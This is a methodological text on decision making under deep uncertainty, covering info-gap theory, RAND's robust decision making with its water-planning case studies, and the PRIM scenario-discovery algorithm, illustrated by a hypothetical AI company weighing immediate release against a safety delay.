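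Phillippo and colleagues' argument about psychological treatments is convincing, but their argument about drugs is weaker. The 0.8 cut-off comes from a convention for describing effect sizes, not from measurements of bias in trials. They accept that having to judge the plausible size of bias may be a weakness of the method, and they cite studies that have measured it. The example also ranks treatments only by their effect, whereas the actual guideline also considered cost.

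*Sensitivity of Treatment Decisions to Bias Adjustment in Network Meta-Analysis*, a conference abstract, reports similar results for a series of published British guidelines. In most cases, only a small proportion of the studies or comparisons could plausibly be biased enough to change the recommendation. These results mostly concern one study or comparison at a time, so several small biases together could still have a larger effect. For more than three biases at once, the researchers found no satisfactory way to draw the boundary where the recommendation changes, and suggested reporting the nearest point on it for each rival treatment.

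### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a related approach called info-gap theory. A decision maker first specifies a result that an action must achieve, and then asks how wrong the best estimates could be before the action failed to achieve it. Integration and Implementation Insights (2019), a blog that carried his account, gives the aim as achieving "necessary outcomes over the widest range of surprise". Formally, the robustness of action a is

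α*(a) = the largest α for which u(X, a) ≥ u_c for every X in U(α)

where u(X, a) is the action's score, u_c is the lowest acceptable score, and U(α) is the set of all input values within a distance α of the best estimates. The set grows as α increases, and the action's robustness is the size of the set just before it includes a value at which the action fails.

Suppose the AI company requires the expected harm from an incident, plus any benefits it forgoes, to stay below a limit. It is unsure of p and of r, the share of the risk that safety work removes, and allows for both being wrong by the same percentage. At baseline, this total is $1.0bn for immediate release and $0.9bn for delay.

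| Limit on expected cost | Robustness of immediate release | Robustness of delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0bn | 0% | 10% |
| $1.2bn | 20% | 27% |
| $1.5bn | 50% | 50% |
| $2.0bn | 100% | 83% |

At a limit of $1.0bn, release has no robustness, because its cost is already at the limit and any increase in p would push it over. Delay tolerates larger errors when the limit is strict, but release does when it is loose, because delaying means paying $0.3bn for safety work that might achieve very little. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better on the best estimates but is more uncertain. The choice depends on what result the decision maker needs, which the nearest crossover point alone does not show.

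Ecologists were early users. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, reanalysed a conservation decision from 1987, allowing both the probabilities and the values placed on outcomes to be wrong. (Despite the title, the method was info-gap theory, not RAND's procedure.)

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, has objected to info-gap decision theory since 2006. In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that the theory cannot handle severe uncertainty because it measures only local robustness, meaning how an action performs around one estimate. His reasoning, given in *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022), is that under deep uncertainty the best estimate may be little more than a guess, and the true value is no more likely to be near it than anywhere else. The calculation stops at the first failure, so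 it leaves out how the action performs beyond that point. In an example from an earlier page on his website, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory (2009)*, applying the theory leads to choosing an action that fails across most of the possible values.

For example, suppose the best estimate of p is 2% and its range is 0.5% to 5%. Action A meets the requirement only when p is between 1.5% and 2.5%, while action B fails only when p is between 2.2% and 2.4%. Info-gap theory ranks A higher because p can move by 0.5 percentage points before A fails, but by only 0.2 percentage points before B fails. Yet A fails over 78% of the range, and B over about 4%.

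Defenders reply that the set U(α) can grow without limit, so the theory is not confined to small errors. Ben-Haim adds, in the abstract of his 2019 book chapter, that the analysis needs neither reliable probabilities nor a known worst case, which is a practical advantage when nobody knows where the range of an input ends. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan also defended the theory, writing in the title of a letter that it "fills a gap in ecological applications". Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, answered that any such gap had been filled decades earlier. He regards info-gap robustness as a version of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the action with the best worst case, but Ben-Haim disputes this.

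Letting the set grow without limit does not resolve the example of A and B, because the set for B stops growing at 2.2%. The objection is strongest when little evidence supports the estimate. Distance from the estimate is a reasonable guide to what is credible for the benefits forgone during a delay, which the company can forecast from past sales, but not for p. An adviser who starts from 5% instead of 2% finds that both actions already exceed a $1.2bn limit, so neither has any robustness. The nearest crossover point has the same weakness, since it is also defined by its distance from a best estimate. Analysts can repeat either calculation from several starting points, or sample the whole range, as robust decision making does.

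### Three or more actions

With more than two actions, each pair has its own break-even boundary, but a boundary affects the choice only where the two tied actions are better than all the others. Suppose the AI company could also delay for three months, removing 24% of the risk at a cost of $0.15bn. With ℓ at zero, the net gains over immediate release, in billions of dollars, are 12p − 0.15 for a three-month delay and 20p − 0.3 for a six-month delay. At p = 2%, the six-month delay is still best, with a net gain of $0.1bn compared with $0.09bn for the three-month delay. The three-month delay becomes best when p falls below 1.875%, and immediate release becomes best below 1.25%. Immediate release and the six-month delay still tie at p = 1.5%, but the three-month delay is better than both there. With the third option available, p has to fall by only 0.125 percentage points to change the decision,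 rather than 0.5.

In the water-storage study, injection through a well would be worth as much as a dam if treating the water cost 91% less. The basin would still be better than either, so this tie would not change the farmer's choice.

The combination of errors can also determine which action replaces the current one. Phillippo and colleagues studied six clot-dissolving treatments and estimated that treatment 3 had the lowest mortality. They measured bias in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is roughly a 10% change in the odds of death. In one trial, correcting treatment 3's result by 0.12 would have made treatment 4 the best. Correcting treatment 4's result alone would have made treatment 5 the best only if the correction were an implausibly large 5.28. But correcting treatment 3's result by 0.14 and treatment 4's by 0.02 would also have made treatment 5 the best.

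A recommendation can include several treatments. In their migraine example, Phillippo and colleagues recommended any drug that prevented at least half a headache day a month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the most effective drug. Three drugs qualified. A change of 0.09 days a month, or about two hours, in one comparison with placebo would have added a fourth. Bias was unlikely to have hidden that much benefit, since it usually makes drugs look better than they are, but the trials were imprecise enough that chance could have.

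## Robust decision making: testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) tests a plan across the whole plausible range of every input. Once decision makers know where the plan fails, they can change it and test it again. RDM does not need best estimates, so analysts can use it when nobody trusts them. Break-even values and crossover points are of little help in that case, because analysts measure them from best estimates.

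### From prediction to exploration

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about what computer models are for. In the early 1980s RAND was investing heavily in combat simulations, although everyone knew they were imperfect. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict, before the ships arrived, how the war would go. The modellers declined because they thought the simulations were useful for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

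In 1993, the RAND researcher Steven Bankes argued that models serve two different purposes. Some combine the known facts into a stand-in for the real system, and people can use them to predict once they have checked them against reality. Exploratory models only work out what follows from a given set of assumptions. A single run of an exploratory model is of little use because its assumptions may be wrong. But an analyst who compares thousands of runs with different assumptions can see which conclusions hold in nearly all of them and which depend on one or two assumptions.

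Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this idea into a procedure for making decisions. They wanted analysts to consider "hundreds to millions" of scenarios and look for robust strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. An optimal strategy, by contrast, does best under one forecast but may do very badly if that forecast is wrong. In their procedure, people would propose strategies and a computer would search for futures in which those strategies failed.

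Their trial problem was sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with a group of RAND experts playing the parties to the debate. None of the fixed strategies they tried was robust, and they then tried strategies that could change as information arrived. They also counted disagreement about how to value outcomes as part of deep uncertainty, so they scored the runs on four different measures. This let people with different values judge each strategy by their own standard across the same futures.

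### The cycle

In an RDM study, the parties to a decision first agree on what to model. RAND's checklist for this step has four headings, abbreviated XLRM.

| Heading | Meaning | In the delay example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the decision maker's control | p, r, ℓ, H and C |
| L | Levers, the actions available | Release now, or after six months of safety work |
| R | Relationships linking actions and uncertainties to results | The formula for expected cost |
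| M | Measures of success | Expected harm plus benefits forgone, in $bn |

Analysts then generate an ensemble of futures, run every plan through each one, and store the results. They next use scenario discovery, usually with the PRIM algorithm, which narrows the input ranges until most of the remaining futures are failures. Decision makers use these failure conditions to compare what each plan would cost and what it would protect against. They may revise a plan or invent a new one, and the analysts run the ensemble again. In Lempert and colleagues' 2013 summary, the cycle ends when the decision makers settle on a strategy.

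Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, calls this an "agree-on-decisions" process because the parties put off agreeing on assumptions until they have seen how the options perform under many of them. One reason he gives for this approach is political. If a recommendation rests on a forecast, opponents can attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the policy. He also points out that RDM is compatible with ordinary benefit-cost analysis. An analyst can still measure results in money and ask whether benefits exceed costs, but does so in every future instead of once for a single best estimate or probability distribution.

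### Choosing the futures

Suppose the AI company knows every input except p, which could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and ℓ, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Trying ten values of each in every combination takes 100 runs. If all five inputs were uncertain, it would take 100,000 runs, and the 17 inputs of RAND's terrorism-insurance model would take 10¹⁷, which is too many to be practical.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common way round this. To draw n futures, the analyst divides each input's range into n equal slices, draws one value at random from every slice, and then pairs the values of the different inputs at random. Every slice of every input appears exactly once, however many inputs there are. A sample of five futures might look like this, with costs in billions of dollars:

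| Future | p | ℓ | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.34 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.16 | 2.35 | 1.86 |

Release is better in the first two futures, and delay is better in the other three. Each future is a set of inputs, one of which is a probability, so it does not specify whether an incident happens.

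The method guarantees an even spread for each input separately, but not for combinations of inputs. Suppose a plan fails only when three inputs are all in the worst fifth of their ranges. Those futures fill 0.8% of the space, so a sample of 200 would contain one or two of them on average, and perhaps none. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a study of green urban design and stress, describes a related problem with scenario discovery in general. Sparse samples can limit the statistical significance of the scenarios found, and the runs take a lot of computation. The paper proposes concentrating the data in the regions where they are most useful to the search.

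Random pairing can also produce futures that could not occur. If p and H would both be low for a weak model, pairing them at random will create futures in which a weak model causes rare but enormous incidents. The analyst has to remove these combinations or build the link between p and H into the sample.

Reading the sample as a forecast is a more serious misunderstanding. The slices are equal so that the search covers the whole range, which doesn't imply that p is as likely to be 4.7% as 1.9%. In a large sample drawn this way, delay is the worse action in about 35% of futures. If the analyst raises the upper limit for p from 5% to 10%, the figure falls to about 17%. If the analyst keeps the original limits but makes the slices equal in ratio, so that as many futures lie between 0.5% and 1% as between 2% and 4%, it rises to about 61%. The company's situation and the decision boundary, p =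 1.5% / (1 − ℓ), are the same in all three samples, so the percentage reflects how the search was set up and is not the probability that delay is a mistake.

### What counts as a failure

Before searching the results, the analyst has to define a case of interest, a future in which the plan fails. One common test is a performance target, which the plan misses if its cost goes above a limit or some other result is not good enough. Writers on RDM call a plan that passes such a test "satisficing". *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* says the method aims for a strategy with satisficing results in as many scenarios as possible.

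The other common test is regret. In the delay example, an action's regret in a future is

regret = its expected cost − the lowest expected cost of any available action

Take futures 1 and 5 from the sample, and suppose the company has set a target of $1.2bn for expected cost.

| | Future 1 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of release | 0 | 2.35 − 1.86 = $0.49bn |
| Regret of delay | 0.61 − 0.45 = $0.16bn | 0 |
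| Does release meet the target? | Yes | No |
| Does delay meet the target? | Yes | No |

The two tests give different results for delay in both futures. In future 1, delay meets the target, but the company would have done better to release. In future 5, delay misses the target but is still the better action.

A target suits a decision maker who has promised a result or must satisfy a regulator. It can also uncover futures in which every available action fails, which is a reason to look for new actions. But it may flag many futures in which choosing differently would not have helped, while regret flags only those in which another action would have been better. If the analyst sets the regret limit at zero, the cases of interest for delay are exactly the futures in which D is negative, and scenario discovery becomes a search for the conditions that reverse the decision. This search serves the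 same purpose as solving for the boundary, but it works for models that have no formula to solve. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* similarly defines scenario discovery as finding the combinations of inputs for which a policy underperforms the alternatives. RAND's terrorism-insurance study also made this kind of comparison, counting a case against the federal guarantee if taxpayers would have paid less without it.

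With a limit of zero, a reversal worth a few thousand dollars counts as much as one worth hundreds of millions. If the company ignores regret below $0.1bn, the share of sampled futures in which delay fails drops from 35% to about 20%. Regret also depends on which actions the company considers. At p = 1.6%, with the other inputs at baseline, the six-month delay beats immediate release and has no regret. If the company could also delay for three months, as in the earlier version of the example, that option would beat the six-month delay by $0.022bn, and the same future would become a case of interest for the six-month plan.

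### A water plan for Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency (IEUA) supplies imported water to cities east of Los Angeles and treats their wastewater. In 2005 it got slightly more than half its supply from the local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. To keep up with rapid urban growth, it planned that year to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold by 2025. The plan assumed the climate would not change. In 2007 RAND began helping the agency find out what would happen if the climate did change.

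RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the team adapted an existing simulation tool to track the region's water supply and demand through 2040. For the weather, they worked with the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which combined projections from 21 climate models. Summers were almost certain to be warmer by 2030. Winter precipitation could rise by about 10%, but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The other uncertainties included how quickly the agency would reach its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain would seep into the basin, how much water new housing would need, and how climate change would affect water imports.

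Each run calculated the present value of the cost of supplying water, plus the cost of any shortages, which the team priced at about two and a half times what imports then cost. In one future, for example, supply cost $3.4bn and shortages another $1.9bn. The agency decided that the plan failed if the total exceeded $3.75bn, 20% more than the plan would cost if all the planning assumptions held.

The 2005 plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures. According to Lempert and colleagues, it was likely to do so only when three things happened together:

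- precipitation fell by 10% or more
- the share of rain seeping into the aquifers fell by 3% or more
- climate change reduced imports by more than the agency expected

Any one of these alone would leave the plan performing reasonably well, so an analyst who varied one input at a time from the agency's best estimates could easily have concluded that the plan was safe.

RAND ran this part of the analysis only on futures in which precipitation declined, so the 120 failures do not mean the plan has a 60% chance of failing. RAND reports that the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. Testing only drier futures was a sensible way to look for shortages, but it would have hidden the opposite mistake, building more supply than anyone needed. A published summary of Groves, Lempert and colleagues (2008), *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire*, lists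 a wet future with successful recycling as a second weakness of the plan, because customers would pay for water they did not use.

RAND then ran nine plans through the same 200 futures: the original, four versions that added investments immediately and never changed again, and four that added to the plan later if the agency's supply reserves ran low. These are the results for four of them.

| Plan | Futures in which it cost more than $3.75bn |
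|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | about 120 |
| 2005 plan, with further investment if reserves fall | about 30 |
| More dry-year storage and faster recycling now, with further investment if reserves fall | 25 |
| Every proposed investment now | almost none |

Lempert and colleagues report that the agency chose the third plan in the table, although the last plan looks like the strongest. By the agency's own estimates, many of the local investments would have been cheaper than buying imports. But doing everything at once would have taken staff time and political goodwill, which the model's costs did not include. The researchers had no good figures for these burdens, so they ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out and left the agency to weigh that difficulty against each plan's failures.

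Most of the improvement came from the ability to change course. Adding it to the 2005 plan removed about 90 failures, while the extra storage and recycling removed only about five more. That small gain fits RAND's observation that dry-year storage helps in a temporary drought but not when precipitation declines for good, since a lasting decline was part of the failure condition. This result depends on the assumption that the agency would notice its reserves falling and pay for new supply in time.

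Evidence that the study changed what the agency did comes mainly from RAND. In 2008 RAND said only that the agency had begun using the results to explain its plan to partners and argue for the more ambitious investments. The 2013 summary also credits the analysis with building consensus, even among people who doubted climate change. The agency itself provides some support, since it went back to RAND for another study, which IEUA's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) describes as an integral part of its long-term water planning. RAND tested eight combinations of projects against 106 climate projections, and four met demand in more than 90% of the scenarios. The agency concluded that it should concentrate on recycled water, efficiency and supplementary supplies. It particularly valued recycling because the supply does not depend on the weather.

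The newer projections all showed the region getting warmer, but some showed it getting wetter and others drier. Anyone who had read the 2008 result as a 60% chance of failure would have had to revise that estimate heavily. The agency could keep the three failure conditions unchanged because they didn't depend on how likely a dry future was.

### Ensembles without a plan

Many researchers now run large ensembles without using them to test a plan. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) observes that climate-policy modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the analysis directly to design robust policies.

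British nuclear power illustrates the difference. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) describes one group of scenarios in which nuclear output grows to as much as 400 terawatt-hours and another in which almost no new nuclear power is built, so a forecast halfway between them would describe neither group. The cost of building reactors, the terms of financing and competition from other technologies largely determine which group a scenario belongs to.

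A minister deciding whether to guarantee a price for new reactors can learn from the split between the two groups which inputs to worry about, but not whether the guarantee is wise. An RDM study would test the guarantee and its alternatives in the same scenarios and identify those in which the guarantee had high regret. The study might show that the guarantee loses a lot of money when reactors are expensive but saves little when they are cheap, because investors would have built them anyway.

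Coal disappears on schedule in nearly all the German scenarios because the law requires the plants to close by 2038, so the narrow range of results doesn't show that the phase-out is robust. To test whether the policy would survive high gas prices, for example, the analyst has to include the possibility that a future government would repeal the law. An ensemble can test only the assumptions that vary within it. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* finds that scenario and sensitivity analyses mostly vary the values of a model's inputs. Every run still uses the same equations, so adding more runs won't correct errors in them.

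### Leaving probabilities until late

RDM's treatment of probability is its most disputed feature. A decision maker who ignores what is known about how likely different futures are may spend heavily to guard against one that hardly anyone expects. In the water study, the climate researchers had produced probabilities for changes in rainfall, but a count of 120 failures in 200 futures does not use them.

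Robust decision making also tends to rely on unstated assumptions about probability. Choosing the plan with the fewest failures gives every sampled future the same weight, an assumption that nobody has defended. The comparison depends on these weights if each plan fails in some futures where the other succeeds, but if plan B fails only in futures where plan A fails too, B is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. Even choosing the ranges requires a judgement about probability, since an analyst who stops at p = 5% is treating anything higher as too unlikely to matter.

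RDM's defenders reply that they postpone probabilities rather than reject them. Once the parties know which conditions make a plan fail, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be before another plan became better. That probability is another break-even value, but it applies to a region of futures instead of one input.

In the delay example, the failure region for delay contains every combination of p and ℓ for which release is better. In the large uniform sample, the average regret of delay inside this region is $0.114bn, and the average regret of release outside it is $0.235bn. Let π be the probability that the true values are inside. Delay then has the lower expected regret if

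π × 0.114 < (1 − π) × 0.235

which holds when π is below about 67%. An adviser who puts π at 20% and another who puts it at 60% can both support delay. Neither has to supply a probability for every value of p and ℓ.

The calculation still depends on the uniform sample because both averages come from it. Suppose the advisers believe that if delay is a mistake, it will be a bad one, with p at 0.5% and rivals cancelling half the benefit. The regret of delay in the failure region is then $0.25bn, and the break-even probability falls to about 48%, so the second adviser would now choose release. Postponing probabilities reduces the number of judgements people have to make but doesn't eliminate them.

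A study of the Colorado River took the same approach with more than one region. Lempert describes how researchers ran the US Bureau of Reclamation's river models through 24,000 futures, which varied in climate, water demand and the political response to a crisis. They grouped the futures by how large a response each would require, from business as usual to a transformation of the system. They then drew a map with the probabilities of business as usual and transformation on its two axes, and marked which strategy was best in each part. People who disagree about the river's future can each find their own beliefs on the map, and may discover that the same strategy is best for all of them.

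The argument for waiting is partly psychological. Lempert warns that if analysts present deep uncertainty as a well-understood distribution, decision makers may become overconfident and choose plans that fail when the future turns out differently. There is a little experimental evidence from a test that Lempert reports, in which participants managed a simulated fishery with a decision tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Participants who saw scenarios paid more attention to bad outcomes and chose robust options more often, although only 5% of the available options were robust to the worst cases. This shows that the presentation affects people's choices, but a robust option is better only if the bad outcomes are likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify protecting against them.

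When to assign probabilities should depend on the input. Lempert and colleagues accept that ordinary risk analysis is often useful when people understand the uncertainties well, and most decisions mix well-understood inputs with poorly understood ones. The AI company can forecast C fairly well, so it may as well use a probability distribution for C from the start. Its advisers disagree widely about p, so any distribution chosen for p at the start would mostly reflect the views of whoever chose it.

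## The PRIM algorithm: finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Scenario discovery starts from a table with one row for each future, showing the value of every input and whether the plan failed. If only two inputs vary, an analyst can plot the futures and draw a box around the failures by eye. Nine or 17 inputs are too many to plot, so analysts use PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method) instead.

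Friedman and Fisher (1999), in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, introduced PRIM to search data for regions where an output is much higher than its overall average, and to describe those regions with simple rules about the inputs. They tried it on scientific and commercial databases, and Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) later applied it to clinical data to look for groups of patients with outstanding outcomes. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert adapted it for scenario discovery in a 2010 article. In scenario discovery, the output is 1 for futures of interest (here, those in which the plan fails) and 0 for all others, so the plan usually fails in a region with a high average.

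PRIM describes each region as a box, which sets a lower limit, an upper limit or both on some of the inputs and leaves the others free. Analysts judge a box by two fractions:

coverage = cases of interest inside the box / all cases of interest in the ensemble

density = cases of interest inside the box / all futures inside the box

In machine learning, these measures are called recall and precision. Analysts also want a box to be easy to understand. They call this interpretability and usually measure it by counting the inputs that the box restricts.

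### Peeling

Suppose the AI company tests its six-month delay in 200 futures in which all five inputs vary. In 40 of them the regret of delay is above $0.1bn, and these are the cases of interest. PRIM starts with a box that contains all 200 futures, so coverage is 100% and density is 40/200, or 20%.

The algorithm then shrinks the box by removing, or peeling, a thin slice from one side. With a 5% peel, each slice contains 10 of the 200 futures. Each input has two candidate slices, the 10 futures with its lowest values and the 10 with its highest, so five inputs give ten candidates. For each candidate, PRIM calculates the density of the box that would remain.

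| Input | Density after removing the 10 lowest values | Density after removing the 10 highest values |
|---|---|---|
| p | 33/190 = 17.4% | 40/190 = 21.1% |
| r | 36/190 = 18.9% | 38/190 = 20.0% |
| ℓ | 39/190 = 20.5% | 35/190 = 18.4% |
| H | 36/190 = 18.9% | 38/190 = 20.0% |
| C | 38/190 = 20.0% | 37/190 = 19.5% |

None of the 10 futures with the highest p is a case of interest, because delay does well when an incident is likely. Removing them would raise the density to 21.1%, while removing the 10 with the lowest ℓ would lose one case and leave a density of 20.5%. PRIM therefore removes the futures with the highest p, which lowers the box's upper limit on p from 5% to about 4.8%. It then compares ten new slices, each containing about 5% of the remaining 190 futures, and repeats the process until the box reaches a minimum size.

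The whole procedure, including two later stages called pasting and covering, looks like this:

```
repeat for each new box:
    box = the full range of every input
    trajectory = [box]

    while box holds more than the minimum number of futures:      # peeling
        for each input:
            candidate: box minus the 5% of its futures with the lowest values
            candidate: box minus the 5% of its futures with the highest values
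        box = the candidate with the highest density
        add box to trajectory

    box = the analyst's choice from trajectory

    while some side can move outwards without lowering density:   # pasting
        move the side that gives the highest density

    remove the futures inside box from the ensemble               # covering
until the analyst stops or no acceptable box remains
```

"Patient" refers to the small size of each peel. Friedman and Fisher contrast this with the greedy approach of most rule-finding algorithms, which take the largest immediate improvement. An algorithm that halved the data at each step could cut 200 futures to 50 in two steps, but if the first cut were in the wrong place, only one cut would be left to make up for it. With a 5% peel, PRIM takes about 27 steps to reach the same size. A bad peel removes at most 10 futures, and PRIM can use the remaining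 futures to choose a better input at the next step.

Analysts usually set the peel between 5% and 10%. A smaller, more patient peel is generally better, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* warns that a very small one can trim the ends of a range that the box should have spanned completely. A thin slice can easily contain no cases by chance. If an input has no effect on whether delay fails, a slice of 10 futures has about a 10% chance of containing no cases. A 1% peel removes only two futures, which contain no cases about 64% of the time. PRIM could then restrict the input needlessly.

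### Choosing which slice to remove

Comparing slices by the density they leave behind is fair when the slices are all the same size. Their sizes can differ when an input consists of categories, because PRIM can only remove a category whole. Suppose the company's ensemble also includes three possible laws on AI releases, and that 60 futures have a law that makes every company wait. Delay rarely fails under that law, because rivals can't release first, and only five of the 60 futures are cases. Removing them leaves 35 cases in 140 futures, a density of 25%. That is higher than the 21.1% left by removing the highest values of p, but mainly because the slice is six times as large. Removing the larger slice also discards an eighth of the cases.

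*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) compares the original criterion with two that Friedman and Fisher suggested for this problem. Let n and y be the number of futures in the box and the box's density before the peel, and let n′ and y′ be the same quantities afterwards.

| Criterion | Formula | Highest p (10 futures, no cases) | Universal law (60 futures, 5 cases) |
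|---|---|---|---|
| Density afterwards | y′ | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| Gain per future removed | (y′ − y) / (n − n′) | 0.105 points | 0.083 points |
| The same gain, multiplied by the futures left | n′(y′ − y) / (n − n′) | 20 points | 11.7 points |

The original criterion selects the law, and both alternatives select p. The formula in the last row simplifies to the density of the box minus the density of the slice, so using it means removing the slice with the lowest density, whatever its size.

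Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested the criteria on data from earlier studies. In Bryant and Lempert's data, every input was continuous, so the slices were equal in size, and the original criterion and the gain per future removed produced the same boxes until density reached 100%. The results differed for a model of the European carbon-trading scheme, which had 46 uncertain inputs of mixed types and 20,000 futures. The original criterion tended to remove whole categories, and both alternatives found boxes with better coverage and density. This is only one model with mixed inputs, but the alternatives were about as good or better in every comparison, so an analyst has little reason to keep the original.

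### Why coverage, density and simplicity conflict

The uniform sample in which only p (0.5% to 5%) and ℓ (0 to 0.5) vary shows why no box is best on every measure. The regret of delay is above $0.1bn whenever p × (1 − ℓ) is below 1%. The edge of this region is a curve that rises from p = 1% when ℓ is zero to p = 2% when ℓ is 0.5. A box has straight sides, so it must either include some futures above the curve or leave out some below it.

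| Box | Inputs restricted | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 2% | 1 | 100% | 59% |
| p below 1.5% | 1 | 92% | 81% |
| p below 1.5% and ℓ above 0.1 | 2 | 79% | 88% |
| p below 1.5% and ℓ above 0.2 | 2 | 64% | 94% |
| p below 1% | 1 | 56% | 100% |

Lowering the limit on p from 2% to 1.5% removes many futures in which delay does not fail, but also some in which it does. Restricting ℓ as well makes the box follow the curve more closely and raises density further, but it also lowers coverage further and makes the description longer. Removing a restriction can only enlarge the box, so coverage stays the same or rises, and density usually falls.

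Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, concluded that no single formula could combine the three measures for every purpose. He treated a result as less interpretable the more boxes it had and the more inputs they restricted. Neither count directly measures whether people will understand the result. A box that restricts rainfall, imports and recycling may be clearer to a water manager than one that restricts two abstract model parameters. The university lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) calls interpretability "highly subjective".

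PRIM optimizes only density. The analyst considers coverage and interpretability afterwards, when choosing among the boxes (Kwakkel, 2018, *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*).

### Picking a box from the trajectory

Each peel produces a slightly smaller box than the one before, and the whole sequence is the peeling trajectory. In the company's ensemble of 200 futures, it might include these boxes:

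| Futures in the box | Cases of interest | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 190 | 40 | 100% | 21.1% | 1 |
| 120 | 39 | 97.5% | 32.5% | 2 |
| 80 | 37 | 92.5% | 46.3% | 2 |
| 50 | 35 | 87.5% | 70% | 3 |
| 35 | 28 | 70% | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 25% | 100% | 5 |

An analyst usually plots density against coverage and looks for the point after which further peeling loses too much coverage for the density it gains. Going from 80 futures to 50 raises density by about 24 percentage points and lowers coverage by only 5. Going from 50 to 35 adds another 10 points of density but loses 17.5 points of coverage and restricts a fourth input. The box with 50 futures is therefore a reasonable choice. If its limits are p below 2.2%, ℓ above 0.1 and C above $0.28bn, the company can say that delay fails in 70% of the sampled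 futures that meet these three conditions, and that these futures include 35 of the 40 failures.

The choice also depends on what the company will do with the box. If it wants to know when delay is safe, it needs high coverage, because any failure outside the box is one it did not foresee. If it plans to cancel the delay whenever the box's conditions hold, density matters more. With the 80-future box, it would cancel in 43 futures where delay did not fail, compared with 15 for the 50-future box and 7 for the 35-future box.

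Analysts who accept the software's default may get a poor box. TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring transport models, initially selects the last box on the trajectory, which has the highest density and the lowest coverage. In an example from its documentation, that box restricts six inputs and has a density of 99.6%, but its coverage is only 21%, so it misses nearly four-fifths of the cases of interest.

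### Pasting and covering

PRIM sets each limit while the limits on other inputs are still loose, so later peels can make an earlier limit unnecessarily tight. In the pasting stage, the algorithm tries moving the sides of the box outwards again. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) explain in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* that the box keeps growing as long as its density does not fall. Suppose the analyst had picked the box with 35 futures and 28 cases, and the next two futures above its limit on p were both cases. Adding them gives 30 cases in 37 futures, which raises density from 80% to 81.1% and coverage from 70% to 75%. Pasting usually makes only small corrections. Arzamasov and Böhm left it out of their main experiments after finding that it had little influence on the results.

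A plan may fail for more than one reason. The Inland Empire water plan could fall short in dry futures and waste money in wet ones. One box drawn around both groups would also include the harmless futures between them. To avoid this, the analyst removes the futures in the first box from the ensemble and runs the search again on the rest, a step called covering. In the delay example, removing the 50-future box leaves 150 futures with five cases, a density of 3.3%. Five scattered cases are unlikely to support a second box, so an analyst would probably stop there.

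EMA Workbench's *prim*, the manual page for a Python version of the algorithm, describes an alternative to ordinary covering in which the futures in the first box stay in the ensemble but no longer count as cases. This discourages overlap, because the former cases lower the density of any second box that includes them. Ordinary covering removes the futures in the first box, so a second box can extend into that space without lowering its density. The two methods can therefore give different second boxes.

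### Testing whether a restriction is an accident

PRIM compares many slices at every step and picks the best, so it may restrict an input that lined up with the failures by chance in one sample. Bryant and Lempert used two checks for this.

The quasi-p-value test asks how easily chance could explain the contribution of a single restriction. The analyst removes that restriction, keeps the others, and notes the density of the larger box. In the delay example, the box without its limit on C holds 60 futures and 36 cases, a density of 60%. With the limit it holds 50 futures and 35 cases. If each of those 50 futures had a 60% chance of being a case, the number of cases would follow a binomial distribution, and the probability of 35 or more would be

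P(X ≥ 35), where X ~ Binomial(50, 0.6), ≈ 0.10

Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in ten, so this test gives weak support for the restriction on C. The restriction on p might be much better supported. If the box without it held 130 futures and 38 cases, its density would be 29%, and the probability of 35 or more cases in 50 futures at that rate would be far below one in a million.

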